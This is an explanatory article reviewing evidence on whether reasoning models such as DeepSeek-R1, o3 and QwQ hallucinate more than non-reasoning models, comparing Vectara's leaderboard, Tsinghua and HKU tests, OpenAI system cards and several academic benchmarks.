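# Do reasoning models hallucinate more? The DeepSeek-R1 hallucination debate

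## What is a hallucination, and what did Vectara measure in DeepSeek-R1?

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or that has no support in the text the model was supposed to rely on. Language models write by predicting which words are likely to come next, and likely words can form a false statement, so chatbots have hallucinated for as long as they have been in wide use. Reasoning models are a newer kind of language model that works through a problem in a written chain of thought, often a long one, before answering. This has made them much better at mathematics and programming. Whether it also makes them hallucinate more became a public question in early 2025, when Vectara, a company that sells software for searching and summarising business documents, tested a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1.

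The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It had built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, as Semafor noted in a February 2025 report on Vectara's test. V3 is a general-purpose model that answers without a long chain of thought, so it is the natural non-reasoning model to compare with R1. A difference between them should come from what DeepSeek did to turn V3 into R1. Developers have several methods for turning a general-purpose model into a reasoning model, and they often combine them. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example answers, which it learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems in fields such as mathematics or code and is rewarded when a checker finds its final answer correct. Distillation is fine-tuning on reasoning text that a stronger model wrote.

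Researchers use "hallucination" for both unfaithful statements and factual errors. An unfaithful statement is one that a given source text does not support, even if it is true. A factual error is a false statement about the world. For example, if a news article gives the wrong year for an election, a summary that repeats the year is faithful but contains a factual error. Silently correcting the year would make the summary accurate but unfaithful. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a University of Hong Kong evaluation of 37 Chinese and American models, scored the two separately and found most models better at avoiding unfaithful statements than factual errors. Vectara's test measures only unfaithful statements, so it cannot show how often R1 makes factual errors when it answers from memory.

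### From article to hallucination rate

Vectara has kept a public leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023, and it tested R1 with the same procedure as every other model. According to the board's documentation page, *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara sends each model 1,000 short documents and computes the rates on the 831 that every model summarised. Content filters blocked each of the others for at least one model. Most of the documents are news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Vectara and the University of Waterloo, also lists BBC News and Wikipedia as sources and gives a median length of about 217 words. A quarter of the texts have 42 words or fewer, so many are fragments.

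Vectara told the model to write a concise summary of the passage and to "stick to the answers provided solely by the text". It set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. It then ran each article and its summary through the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a classifier it had trained to score summaries from 0 (the article does not support the summary) to 1 (the article fully supports it). In describing a later version of the leaderboard, Vectara says it counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that do. Each such summary counts once, however many unsupported claims it contains, and even one unsupported adjective is enough if it lowers the score below the cut-off.

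By this measure, R1 hallucinated in 14.3% of its summaries and V3 in 3.9%, according to Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*. On 831 articles, that is about 119 summaries against 32, a gap far too wide to be chance. The Vectara board lists both models as answering every time, so V3 didn't get its lower rate by declining to summarize hard articles. R1's summaries were also slightly shorter, averaging 77 words against V3's 88, so its higher rate isn't explained by longer summaries leaving more room for error.

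The scores behind the rates are more informative than the rates. R1's median score was 0.91 and V3's was 0.93, so their typical summaries are about equally well supported. But R1's scores vary more, with a reported standard deviation of 0.23, against 0.06 for V3. (The V3 figure looks too low, since a mean of 0.92 with 3.9% of scores under 0.5 requires a standard deviation of at least 0.08, but the contrast with R1 remains.) So R1 mostly keeps to the source, but a minority of its summaries score much worse than the rest. Vectara guessed that many of these are borderline cases. If so, a good part of the fourfold gap in rates depends on where the cutoff of 0.5 is set, since a summary at 0.45 and one at 0.55 may differ by very little. We can't tell from the published statistics, because a smaller group of plain failures could produce the same medians and spreads.

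Vectara also graded the summaries with LLM judges, which are language models used to assess another model's output. Following the method of FACTS, a Google benchmark, it averaged the verdicts of two judges from a pool of three (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Depending on the pair, R1's hallucination rate was between 3.1% and 4.4% and V3's was between 2.0% and 3.0%. R1's rate was higher with every pair, but it was only about one and a half times V3's, compared with nearly four times under HHEM. The gap shrank from ten percentage points to a little over one. Since the summaries were the same, most of the original gap comes from cases that HHEM counted as hallucinations and the LLM judges did not.

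### Other reasoning models on the same board

Vectara's follow-up post, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, compares R1 with V3, along with three more pairs of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen and QwQ). In each pair, the reasoning model had the higher hallucination rate. The table below adds three comparisons from Vectara's leaderboard as of August 2025. Each rate is the share of summaries that HHEM counted as hallucinated.

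| Model with little or no reasoning | Model with reasoning | First model's rate | Second model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | o1 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.4% | 4.5% |
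| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 build | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 build | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 4.9% | 1.4% |

The first four rows differ widely in how well they support the idea that reasoning models hallucinate more. Across 831 articles, GPT-4o and o1 differ by only seven or eight hallucinated summaries and the two Gemini models by about four, and chance could easily produce gaps that small. The LLM judges even put the OpenAI pair in the opposite order, with GPT-4o between 1.4% and 1.9% and o1 between 0.9% and 1.4%. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning models in general hallucinate more. QwQ-32B-Preview is the only other model with a jump like R1's, and length may have contributed to it, since its summaries averaged 202 words, three times as long as those of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

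The later rows do not follow the pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored practically the same with and without its chain of thought, and GPT-5 did considerably better when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 reached similar rates within months, partly because R1 improved but also because V3's rate doubled between its first build and the March 2025 build. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (16.3%) and Google's PaLM 2 (14.1%), both older models without reasoning training, had rates close to R1's 14% on the same list.

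### Benign hallucinations and the human check

R1 added details to some of its summaries that were not in the source articles. One 13-word article in the test contained only the title *Weekly Idol* and a sentence naming the show's two hosts, the comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and the rapper Defconn. R1 described *Weekly Idol* as a "South Korean" television show. The show is South Korean, but the article doesn't say so. Another article reported that police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house" in a warehouse near Ashbourne. R1's summary called it a cannabis grow house.

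Vectara classes both as benign hallucinations, meaning additions that the source does not support but that world knowledge or common sense does, so that a reader accepts them. The category comes from FaithBench, an earlier set of human-labelled summaries that Vectara staff had worked on. Few people would object to "South Korean". "Cannabis" is a sound guess about a grow house, but a careful news editor might well cut it because it is still a guess about what the police found, in a report that also mentions an arrest. Tamber and colleagues point out that human annotators often disagree about such borderline cases.

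To learn how common benign additions were, Vectara randomly chose 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged only one of the two models' summaries. Five annotators read all 100 summaries. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's, of which 33 were benign, and in 19 of V3's, of which 7 were benign. The more serious cases were almost equal in number, with 13 for R1 and 12 for V3.

Of R1's hallucinations, 13 of 46 (28.3%) were not benign, compared with 12 of 19 (63.2%) for V3. If these shares held across the whole test, the rate of non-benign hallucinations would be about 4.0% for R1 (28.3% of 14.3%) and 2.5% for V3 (63.2% of 3.9%). R1 would still be worse, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 3.7, which is close to what the LLM judges found.

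This calculation is only a rough guide, mainly because of how Vectara picked the pairs. The sample excluded articles on which HHEM flagged both summaries or neither, and nobody knows what share of the hallucinations in those summaries was benign. Vectara concedes that its selection may have inflated R1's benign share. HHEM flagged exactly one summary in each pair, 50 in all, while the annotators marked 65, so HHEM had passed at least 15 summaries that people considered hallucinated. Most of those were V3's, since HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries but only 70% of V3's. The hallucinations used to calculate V3's share, of which there were only 19, are therefore largely a different sort from the ones behind the 3.9%. They also suggest that 3.9% is an undercount.

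### How far to trust the detector

Vectara sells hallucination detection, so it has a commercial interest in these results. Both of its posts on R1 argue that HHEM is a better detector than an LLM judge. The argument in the first post is weak because it assumes that a small rise HHEM registered from GPT-4o to o1 was real. The LLM judges had not registered the rise, and Vectara suggested that they might have missed it.

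The follow-up post has better evidence. On the 50 pairs, a plain LLM judge agreed with the annotators on 14% of R1's summaries and 63% of V3's, well below HHEM on R1 and somewhat below it on V3. A judge that passed every summary would have scored nearly the same, 8% on R1 and 62% on V3. At 14% agreement, the plain judge must also have missed several of R1's 13 serious cases, not just harmless additions. When Vectara told the judge to check each summary sentence by sentence, agreement on R1 rose to 78%. However, the R1 sample favors strict detectors. Because 46 of its 50 summaries contained hallucinations, a detector that flagged all 50 would have scored 92%, higher than HHEM.

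But Vectara's own researchers later found GPT-4o more accurate than HHEM. Tamber and colleagues compared detectors on four human-labelled datasets by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of faithful ones it passes. Guessing scores 50%. On whole summaries, the open version of HHEM averaged 65.8%, and GPT-4o with the best prompt tested reached 77.4%. The comparison leaves out FaithBench's benign cases, where HHEM may have its advantage. It may also have tested a different classifier from the one used for the leaderboard, since Tamber and colleagues write that the leaderboard ran on the open version of HHEM, while its documentation names the commercial one. Still, the two sets of results together make it hard to treat HHEM as more accurate in general, though it seems to be stricter about additions that happen to be true.

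The choice of detector can change which model looks worse. Tamber and colleagues built a new judge, FaithJudge, which is given human-labelled examples of hallucinations in other models' responses to the same source before it grades a new one. Across ten models, the HHEM board ordered 16 of the 45 possible pairs differently from a ranking based on human labels, while FaithJudge ordered 6 differently. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 9.8% for the May 2025 build of R1 and 15.9% for GPT-4o. The HHEM board reverses that order, with R1 at 7.7% and GPT-4o at 1.5%. Part of the reversal may come from the material, because FaithJudge also covers question answering and writing from structured data, and some of its summarisation articles were chosen because they are hard to grade.

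### The leaderboard after R1

By late 2025 the original test had become too easy, with the best models all scoring hallucination rates of around 1%, so Vectara replaced the dataset. The new one has over 7,700 articles instead of 1,000, covering fields such as law, medicine and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). About half the articles are technically dense, such as one from a processor's reference manual. The new prompt is more explicit about outside knowledge: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Under this prompt, "South Korean" breaks an explicit rule. Vectara computes the rate only on articles that a model summarises, and separately reports how many the model answered.

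Rates rose across the board, and reasoning models did poorly. At the launch, Vectara gave Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro a rate of 13.6%, and put GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 all above 10%. The lowest rate, 3.3%, went to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. The old and new figures are not comparable; gpt-oss-120b, for example, had scored 2.4% on the original articles. In January 2025 R1 had been an outlier among reasoning models from the large developers, but on the harder test the best-known of them also had rates above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of those on the launch list.

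The first figure has stayed in use longer than the test that produced it. In May 2026 the South Korean news site Digital Today reported the 14.3% and 3.9% figures as a warning about AI agents that trade cryptocurrency. It took them from the trade outlet BeInCrypto and described R1 as DeepSeek's latest reasoning model. A newer build of R1 had scored 7.7% on the same test articles at least nine months earlier.

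## What did the debate in China add?

R1 spread quickly through China. Its answers became trending topics on social media, and Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI digital employees" built with DeepSeek, the technology news site TechNode reported in March 2025. Firms also put DeepSeek into their products. Tiger Brokers, a Beijing-based financial technology company, used it for financial analysis. A user of the social network Weibo asked the tool how investors had gone from valuing Alibaba as an e-commerce business to valuing it as a technology company. The answer put e-commerce at 55% of Alibaba's revenue, with a peak of 80%, and cloud computing at more than 20%. The user checked Alibaba's financial reports and found that the model had made the figures up.

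TechNode then cited Vectara's 14.3% and 3.9% as evidence that long chains of thought make hallucination more likely. It suggested that R1's training had rewarded answers that please users, but gave no evidence for this. The Alibaba case does little to support either claim. TechNode doesn't say which DeepSeek model Tiger Brokers used, or whether V3 would have done better. The invented revenue shares are also factual errors, which Vectara's test does not measure.

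### The Tsinghua tests

A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing had already looked for factual errors directly. Its results appeared in a February 2025 slide deck by Zhang Jiacheng, a postdoctoral researcher in Professor Shen Yang's group. The deck's first example resembles the Alibaba case. When asked how the finance industry was using DeepSeek, the model described an unnamed leading bank that had cut its bad-loan rate by 4.2 percentage points.

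Zhang (2025), in *DeepSeek与AI幻觉* ("DeepSeek and AI hallucinations"), ran two tests on V3, R1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max and ByteDance's Doubao. One used 100 randomly generated prompts that imitated everyday use. The other used 300 questions designed to bring out factual errors, on subjects such as health, science, history and music. Human annotators judged the answers in both tests and cross-checked the results. The team also tested V3 and R1 with web search on.

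| Model | Everyday prompts with a hallucination | Factual questions with a hallucination | Factual questions, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2% | 29.67% | 24.67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3% | 22.33% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2% | 27.67% | not tested |
| Doubao | 0% | 19% | not tested |

On the everyday prompts, R1 and V3 differ by one answer in a hundred, which is too small a difference to mean anything. The factual questions are more informative. V3 got 89 of the 300 wrong and R1 got 67, so R1 did better, the reverse of Vectara's result. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is √((0.297 × 0.703 + 0.223 × 0.777) / 300), or about 3.6 percentage points. The 7.3-point gap is about twice that. If the two models were equally prone to error, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25. Both models probably tend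 to miss the same hard questions, which would make the true margin of error a little smaller than this formula gives. So R1's lead over V3 is probably real, but it could easily be smaller on a second set of 300 questions. The differences between R1 and the other two models are too small to rank them.

Some were trick questions, such as why Li Kui, a character in the classic novel *Water Margin*, wreaked havoc on Mount Wutai. In the novel, another character, Lu Zhishen, does that. Doubao's answer corrected the mistake. V3's answer was that Li Kui had got drunk and blundered into the temple. R1's answer was a more elaborate fabrication in which an impostor abducted a woman and Li Kui, believing that the outlaw leader Song Jiang had done it, stormed up the mountain to demand an explanation.

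Web search removed all the errors on the everyday prompts, but only 15 of V3's 89 errors and 10 of R1's 67 on the factual questions. Traps may partly explain this, since a search helps little if the model doesn't check the question itself. With search on, R1 made 17 fewer errors than V3, down from 22 fewer without it, and the remaining gap is about 1.7 standard errors.

The deck leaves out how the annotators scored a model that declined to answer, which matters for all these rates. If they counted these responses as free of hallucination, a model that often declined could get a low rate without answering more questions correctly.

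### Why reasoning might work both ways

Zhang quotes Vectara's figures alongside the team's own and concludes that reasoning can both reduce and increase hallucination. It can reduce hallucination because a model that works through a problem in steps makes fewer logical mistakes, keeps better track of context, and can rule out misleading options before it answers.

Zhang gives three reasons for an increase in hallucinations. A model that is good at connecting facts may add connections that don't exist. If it knows that a scientist invented a technology in 1990, for example, it may add a 1995 Nobel Prize that the scientist never won. It may also be too confident, giving a plausible wrong answer where a weaker reasoner would say "I don't know". Finally, it may reason correctly from a false assumption to a false conclusion.

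The deck contains no direct test of any of these. The Nobel example resembles the details that R1 added to its summaries in Vectara's test. Testing the point about confidence would require a count of abstentions, which the deck doesn't include. The Li Kui question illustrates the point about false assumptions well, but V3 and Qwen2.5-Max, which don't use a long chain of thought, accepted the false premise too.

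### The Hong Kong benchmark

A larger test followed in September 2025, when the University of Hong Kong (HKU) evaluated 37 models in a Chinese-language context (*Beware AI's Tall Tales*). HKU's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025) gives each model a factual score and a faithfulness score, where higher is better, and averages the two for a final score. For the factual score, the models had to retrieve information, identify false facts and notice contradictory premises.

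HKU defines faithfulness more broadly than Vectara does. A model loses points for contradicting the text it was given, but also for leaving out part of what the user asked for or getting the format wrong. A low score may therefore reflect poor instruction-following as much as made-up content.

HKU's ranking covers several models both with and without a thinking mode, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The table below also includes DeepSeek's two models and, as a looser comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3.

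| Without long reasoning → with it | Factual score | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus → thinking | 64 → 73 | 96 → 92 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro → thinking | 57 → 60 | 88 → 84 |
| Qwen 3 → thinking | 51 → 55 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 3 → thinking | 36 → 29 | 84 → 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49 → 52 | 80 → 68 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 53 → 49 | 80 → 100 |

Thinking raised the factual scores of Claude, Doubao and Qwen, but it lowered the faithfulness scores of Claude and Doubao and left Qwen's unchanged. DeepSeek's R1 likewise scored slightly higher than V3 on facts and much lower on faithfulness. This agrees with the earlier results, in which R1 made fewer factual errors than V3 in Tsinghua's tests and more unfaithful statements in Vectara's.

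The evidence for the faithfulness half of the pattern is weak, though. All 37 faithfulness scores are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 equally weighted questions. If HKU scored the test that way, Claude and Doubao each got one fewer question right when thinking, and R1 got three fewer right than V3. On 25 questions, a difference of three is only about one standard error.

The pattern also has exceptions. Grok 3 did worse on both scores when it reasoned. OpenAI's o3 scored lower than GPT-4o on facts but perfectly on faithfulness, the opposite of the pattern in DeepSeek's models. HKU concludes that reasoning models such as Qwen 3 (Thinking) and Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) avoid hallucinations better than general-purpose models. The final scores of these two are two or three points higher than without thinking. But the final scores of Doubao, Grok 3 and DeepSeek are one to seven points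 lower with reasoning. R1 finished joint 20th with 60 points, and V3 finished joint 14th with 65.

In April 2025 Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu and one of DeepSeek's most prominent critics, told Baidu's developer conference that DeepSeek's model was slower, more expensive and more prone to hallucination than its domestic competitors. Li was launching two competing models, Ernie 4.5 Turbo and X1 Turbo, at the same event, according to OODA Loop's *Baidu founder highlights ‘shrinking’ demand for DeepSeek’s text-based AI*. In the same HKU ranking, both Baidu models beat R1 on faithfulness (84 for X1 Turbo and 72 for Ernie 4.5 Turbo, against 68), but both trailed R1 and V3 on facts. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro is better evidence for Li's criticism, because it beat R1 and V3 on both scores.

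### Errors inside the chain of thought

A model can also hallucinate in its reasoning and still answer correctly. In *Survey on Hallucination in Reasoning Large Language Model* (August 2025), Liu, Lu and Wei of Minzu University of China gave six reasoning models, including R1 and OpenAI's o1, 50 multiple-choice questions each about books on the school curriculum, such as *Journey to the West* and *Jane Eyre*. They checked the models' chains of thought for misreadings, invented plot details and faulty logic, and found hallucinations from every model. o1 answered 36 questions correctly, but its reasoning contained a hallucination in 22 of those cases.

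R1 had the fewest hallucinations in a preliminary evaluation, so the researchers used it to check their own labels. It agreed with 198 of the 300 labels. When the researchers reviewed the other 102, they kept the human label in 81, so R1 was a much less reliable checker than its evaluation result might suggest. The study shows that a correct answer is poor evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound, which is a problem for schools that want students to learn from the explanation. It can't show whether reasoning adds errors to the final answer, because Liu and colleagues tested no non-reasoning models.

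### DeepSeek's update

DeepSeek released R1-0528, a new build of R1, on 28 May 2025. Its release note listed reduced hallucinations among the improvements, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528*. *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that DeepSeek claimed 50 percent fewer hallucinations in rewriting and summarising. *DeepSeek-R1-0528* (2025), a product page from 302.AI, which sells access to the model, gives the reduction as 45–50 percent.

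Vectara's leaderboard supports a reduction of that size. The new build's hallucination rate of 7.7% is 46% lower than the original R1's, on the type of task that DeepSeek's claim covers. The improvement also counts against TechNode's view that long chains of thought cause the hallucinations. SemiAnalysis reports that R1-0528 uses about 23,000 tokens per question on a mathematics competition, up from 12,000 for the first build. Nobody has published the equivalent figures for summaries, where the chains are probably far shorter. Still, DeepSeek made the model more faithful while training it to reason for longer.

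R1-0528 did not get better at recalling facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that a model answers from memory, it got 27.8% right, down from 30.1% for the original R1, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025). *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao et al., 2025) cites the original R1's score as an improvement and contrasts it with the more severe hallucination that OpenAI observed in o3.

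A model can summarise more faithfully yet recall fewer facts because the two tasks make different demands. A summary has to keep to the article, and further training can teach a model to add less of its own. But to answer a SimpleQA question, the model needs to have learned the fact already, mostly during its initial training on huge amounts of text. Alibaba Cloud's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* explains that the update uses the same base model as the first R1 and that only the later training changed. DeepSeek didn't repeat the initial training, so there was little reason to expect R1-0528 to recall more facts.

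The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that R1-0528 states more falsehoods, either, because the published figure is the share of questions answered correctly and doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. The new build gave 23 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions than the old one, so it made more false statements only if its abstentions rose by fewer than 23 per 1,000. DeepSeek's published results don't give the number of abstentions, so the SimpleQA scores don't show whether the update made R1 more or less likely to invent an answer from memory.

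## Do reasoning models invent more when they answer from memory?

OpenAI widened the debate in April 2025, when it released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In the models' system card, a report on safety tests, OpenAI (2025) compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on two sets of factual questions. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. SimpleQA, on which DeepSeek's updated R1 did slightly worse, has about 4,000 short questions on a wide range of subjects.

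On PersonQA, o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16%. The newer o3 answered 59% correctly but hallucinated on 33%, about twice o1's rate. The smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and hallucinated on 48%. On SimpleQA, the hallucination rates were 44% for o1, 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, since small models know less about the world. It said o3 hallucinated more because it "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. It added that the cause needed more research.

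The published figures suggest that o3 hallucinated more than o1 on PersonQA both because it attempted more questions and because a larger share of its answers were wrong. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o1 attempted 63% of them (47% right, 16% wrong) and declined the rest, while o3 attempted 92% (59% right, 33% wrong). The share of attempts that were wrong rose from about 25% to 36%. If o3 had attempted 92% of the questions at o1's error rate, it would have hallucinated on about 23% of all questions instead of 33%.

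That doesn't mean o3 knew less. Presumably o1 declined the questions it was least sure of, and a model that attempts harder questions will get more of them wrong. The totals are consistent with o3 having matched o1 on the questions o1 attempted, then guessed at most of the others and got two in five of those right. On SimpleQA, o1 already attempted 91% of the questions, so o3 could add few guesses. It attempted every question, and errors per attempt rose only from 48% to 51%.

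The assumption about the denominator matters because OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers". If OpenAI also counted hallucinations as a share of attempts, the errors per attempt would be 16% for o1 and 33% for o3, a larger deterioration. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not published PersonQA. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post, *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, that he could find no further details of the test. He doubted that the rise from 16% to 33% was interesting enough to justify the dozens of headlines about it.

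### GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on the same questions

According to Willison's paraphrase of those headlines, o3 and o4-mini hallucinated far more than "previous models". They did hallucinate far more than o1, but o1 is also a reasoning model, so comparing it with o3 can't isolate the effect of reasoning. OpenAI had already published PersonQA results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which answer without a long chain of thought. The table below combines the April figures with those from the GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) and the o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025). The last two columns again assume that both rates are shares of all questions.

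| Model | Reasoning model | Correct | Hallucinated | Attempted | Errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 28% | 52% | 80% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 78% | 19% | 97% | 20% |
| o1-mini | yes | 20% | 27% | 47% | 58% |
| o3-mini | yes | 22% | 15% | 37% | 41% |
| o1, February 2025 | yes | 55% | 20% | 75% | 27% |
| o1, April 2025 | yes | 47% | 16% | 63% | 25% |
| o3 | yes | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% |
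| o4-mini | yes | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% |

Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was trained to reason, yet GPT-4o had the highest hallucination rate of all the models and GPT-4.5 had the lowest rate of errors per attempt. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and it seems to have done well mainly because it had learned more of the answers. The models also differ in size, age and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning either. But it does rule out the simple reading of the April results, that OpenAI's models hallucinated little until it trained them to reason.

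The model with the lowest hallucination rate, o3-mini, answered few questions correctly but declined almost two thirds of them. It was much less cautious on SimpleQA, where OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4.5 lists it as 15% correct and 80.3% hallucinated, which means it declined fewer than one question in twenty. PersonQA may draw extra refusals because it asks about people and OpenAI trains its models to withhold some personal data. If so, part of the gap between o1 and o3 could come from a change in how they treat such questions. The two rows for o1 are another reason for caution. OpenAI tests the latest version of each live model, and o1's accuracy fell by eight points between two system cards published seven weeks apart.

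### Matched pairs on short questions

A fairer test compares a reasoning model with the model it was trained from, or with itself with reasoning turned off. In May 2025, Yao and colleagues made this comparison for 12 pairs in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, as far as the released models allowed. They used SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a set of nearly 18,000 easier trivia questions, and had a language model mark the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the pairs.

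| Reasoning training | Without reasoning → with it | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
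| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-distilled version | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Distillation only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-distilled version | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

R1 beat V3 on both tests, which agrees with the Tsinghua team's results on 300 factual questions. All four models that had been through both stages of training improved on both tests. The SimpleQA gains of under a point for Qwen3 and GLM could be chance, but TriviaQA has so many questions that the gains there could not be. Qwen3-32B gives the clearest comparison, because the same model answered both times with only its thinking mode changed.

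Models with only one of the two stages mostly got worse. On TriviaQA, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, lost two thirds of its correct answers, and the small Llama model distilled from R1 lost a quarter. Exceptions included the larger distilled Llama, which gained a point on TriviaQA but lost five on SimpleQA. The comparison between training methods is weaker than the comparison within each pair, because Yao and colleagues tested finished models from different developers rather than training their own. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone were research projects, while R1 and Qwen3 were flagship products, so they may differ in many ways besides the missing stage.

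Like R1-0528's SimpleQA score, these percentages don't show how often the models abstained. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly without web access, and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini to 26%, because the newer model declined to answer about half of them. Accuracy can also drop when a model fails to produce an answer, and some of the models in the pairs test repeated themselves until they ran out of space.

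In the study's tables, R1, Qwen3-32B and both GLM models are exceptions to the increase in hallucination, but later authors have often cited the study as if it had found a uniform increase. For example, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists it among studies "consistently finding" higher hallucination rates in reasoning models.

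### Long answers

R1's advantage over V3 disappears in answers several paragraphs long. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Meta, tested two reasoning models on six sets of open-ended questions, including requests for biographies. An automatic checker, VeriScore, split each answer into separate claims, searched the web for each one and used a language model to judge whether the results supported it. The hallucination rate is the share of claims without support.

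On average, that rate was 55.3% for R1 and 45.0% for V3. It was 61.7% for QwQ-32B and 48.6% for its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B. Both reasoning models did worse than their counterparts on all six sets.

OpenAI's explanation for o3 fits QwQ but not R1. QwQ made more unsupported claims than Qwen but also more correct ones, averaging 27.3 supported claims per answer against 21.9. R1 was less reliable than V3 and also gave less detail, with 27.0 supported claims against 30.7. Even so, when Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the answers for helpfulness, it rated R1's above V3's 55% of the time and QwQ's above Qwen's 68% of the time.

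The absolute rates are probably too high. A true but obscure claim counts as a hallucination if the search doesn't find a page that supports it, and nobody checked the results by hand. This would inflate the rate most for a model that favors obscure details, which could explain some of the gaps. But it is unlikely to explain all of a difference that appears in every set and both pairs.

R1 can recall more facts than V3 and still write less accurate essays. A short question requires only one fact, and a chain of thought gives the model several chances to find it. In a long answer, the model decides how much to add and which details to leave out. R1 also added unsupported details to Vectara's news summaries, even though the prompt contained the facts.

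### Questions that have no answer

Some tests measure invention more directly by asking questions that a model ought to decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some leave out a necessary fact. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. An answer counts as abstaining if it refuses, points out the problem or expresses uncertainty.

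The researchers compared two reasoning models, the R1-distilled version of Llama-3.3-70B and s1.1 (a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B), with the models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, with declines even in mathematics and science, the subjects it was meant to improve. When the researchers deleted the background from a word problem, leaving only the final question, the reasoning models often made up the missing information and solved the problem.

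Both of these models learned to reason by imitating examples, and distilled models also did poorly in the tests of short questions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about R1 itself, which Kirichenko and colleagues did not test. They do have some evidence on reinforcement learning from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved during the earlier stages, except on questions with missing context, then fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

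Longer reasoning did not help the models abstain. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on questions that had answers, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. The R1-distilled Llama showed the same trend. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed results. The models often gave a definite answer after a chain of thought that contained doubts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but that the models don't abstain accordingly.

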